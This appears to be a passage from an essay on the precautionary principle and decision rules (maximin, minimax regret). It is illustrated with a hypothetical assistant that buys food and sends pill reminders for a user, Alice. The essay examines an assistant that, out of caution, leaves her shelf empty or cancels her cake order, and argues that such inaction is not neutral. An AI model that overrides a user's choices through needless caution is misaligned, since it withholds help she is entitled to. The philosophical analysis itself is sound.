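Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the principle against this charge with two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass. Consistency removes Sunstein's contradiction, but more than one version satisfies it in Alice's case. A version that forbids any loss compared with an empty shelf recommends the empty shelf, while one that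 forbids falling more than 9 short of the best purchase recommends both foods. Neither version recommends against its own precaution. Steel notes the same conflict in earlier work, where some scholars interpreted the principle as maximin and others as minimax regret.

Steel's account offers a way to choose between them. Its most basic element is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, which counts against a version that leaves Alice's shelf empty whatever happens. Someone who thinks an assistant should never risk making her worse off will reject this element, and will disagree with Steel about values even if the two agree about Alice.

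Steel also criticizes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use maximin only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it in such cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones.

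Other critics have tried to prove that precaution conflicts with rational choice. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two such results. Under one version of the precautionary principle, the option less likely to cause a catastrophe is better, and options equally likely to cause one are equally good. Suppose two policies each carry a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 20 percent chance of a bad catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of a worse one, and the second has these figures reversed. The two policies are equally good under this principle, but the first is plainly better. A defender can avoid this problem by dropping the claim that equally risky options are equally good.

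Peterson's other result is harder to avoid but proves less than it seems to. It shows that a rule rejecting any option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe conflicts with allowing some trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary goods. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputed Peterson's conclusion, partly because the proof assumed that people can compare the value of all outcomes. Stewart then proved the conflict without that assumption, using only one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is acceptable. But accepting such a pair is close to denying the rule, so a defender who never allows such trade-offs is consistent, if extreme.

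Most defenders want to allow some. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows what two ways of doing so would cost them:

- **Ignoring small differences in risk.** Preferences can then go in a circle. If a planner ignores differences below one percentage point, a policy with a 0.9 percent risk can beat a safe one, and a better-paying policy with a 1.8 percent risk can beat that, yet the safe policy beats the last one.
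- **Ignoring risks below a threshold.** The planner then can't judge policies one at a time, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

An assistant that tolerates small harms faces the second problem. Toast is worth −4 under D1, so it stays within a limit of −5 in any single week, but a year of it adds up to −208. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the assistant judges weeks or years. Stefánsson says these results can be read as a case against the principle or as a list of conditions its defenders must reject, and reports that Steel reads them the second way. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about which conditions a reasonable planner has to satisfy.

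### Why inaction is not neutral

Doing nothing can cause a serious loss. Suppose Alice often leaves her pills in the box, and the assistant can arrange a reminder. Under one reading, she is forgetful and the reminder is worth 100 to her. Under another, she has sensibly decided to stop taking them, and the reminder is a nuisance worth −1. If having no reminder is scored as 0 under both readings, maximin favors no reminder, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret favors the reminder, because sending it wrongly would leave her only 1 worse off than the better choice, while wrongly withholding it would leave her 100 worse off.

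The view that harming someone is worse than failing to help doesn't determine which option counts as inaction. Many people hold this view, and a defender of inaction might use it to argue that the two mistakes shouldn't count equally. But as Steel points out, a government acts when it restricts a chemical, so a duty to avoid causing harm can count against the precaution as well as for it. An assistant also acts when it cancels Alice's weekly cake order to leave her with a safe, empty shelf, so the same duty can count against cancelling.

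Armstrong and Mindermann also found no natural default when they tried to define what it means for a machine to override a person's values. They say a machine does this when it puts her in a situation where her own way of choosing leads to high regret. By this definition, a machine overrides her values if it manipulates her, but also if it leaves her to her usual mistakes when it could have helped. They recognize that a robot that did its best for an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and that their definition doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination. Giving inaction a special status is one way to protect her independence, and it can be a good moral choice, but it isn't neutral.

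### When the learner is unsure which rule to use

If designers can't agree on a decision rule, they might want the assistant to be uncertain about the rule too. This does no harm when the set contains only D1 and D2 and the shelf starts empty, because the assistant stocks both foods under maximin, minimax regret and the unanimity rule. It also stocks both under averaging if the two readings are equally likely. With all four readings in the set, the rules lead to different choices, so the assistant needs a further rule for choosing among the rules.

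If you are unsure about the rules, you can also be unsure about a second rule for what to do in that case. A third rule may contradict the second, and there seems to be no level at which the doubts have to stop. *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem".

Using one of the rules to choose between maximin and minimax regret doesn't settle Alice's case, because each rule selects itself. Maximin leaves the shelf empty, with a worst value of 0, while minimax regret stocks both foods, with a worst value of −4. An assistant that chooses between the rules by maximin therefore picks maximin. If it instead chooses by minimax regret, measured against all four purchases, the largest regret is 10 for the empty shelf and 8 for both foods, so it picks minimax regret. Averaging over the rules would require probabilities for them and a common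 unit for a guaranteed value and a regret.

Some philosophers conclude that at least one principle must apply to an agent whatever the agent believes about it. Designers end the regress in a similar way when they give the assistant a rule it isn't allowed to question. They can defend their choice by pointing to what each rule does for people like Alice, but they have to rely on their own view of what she values to judge which results are good.
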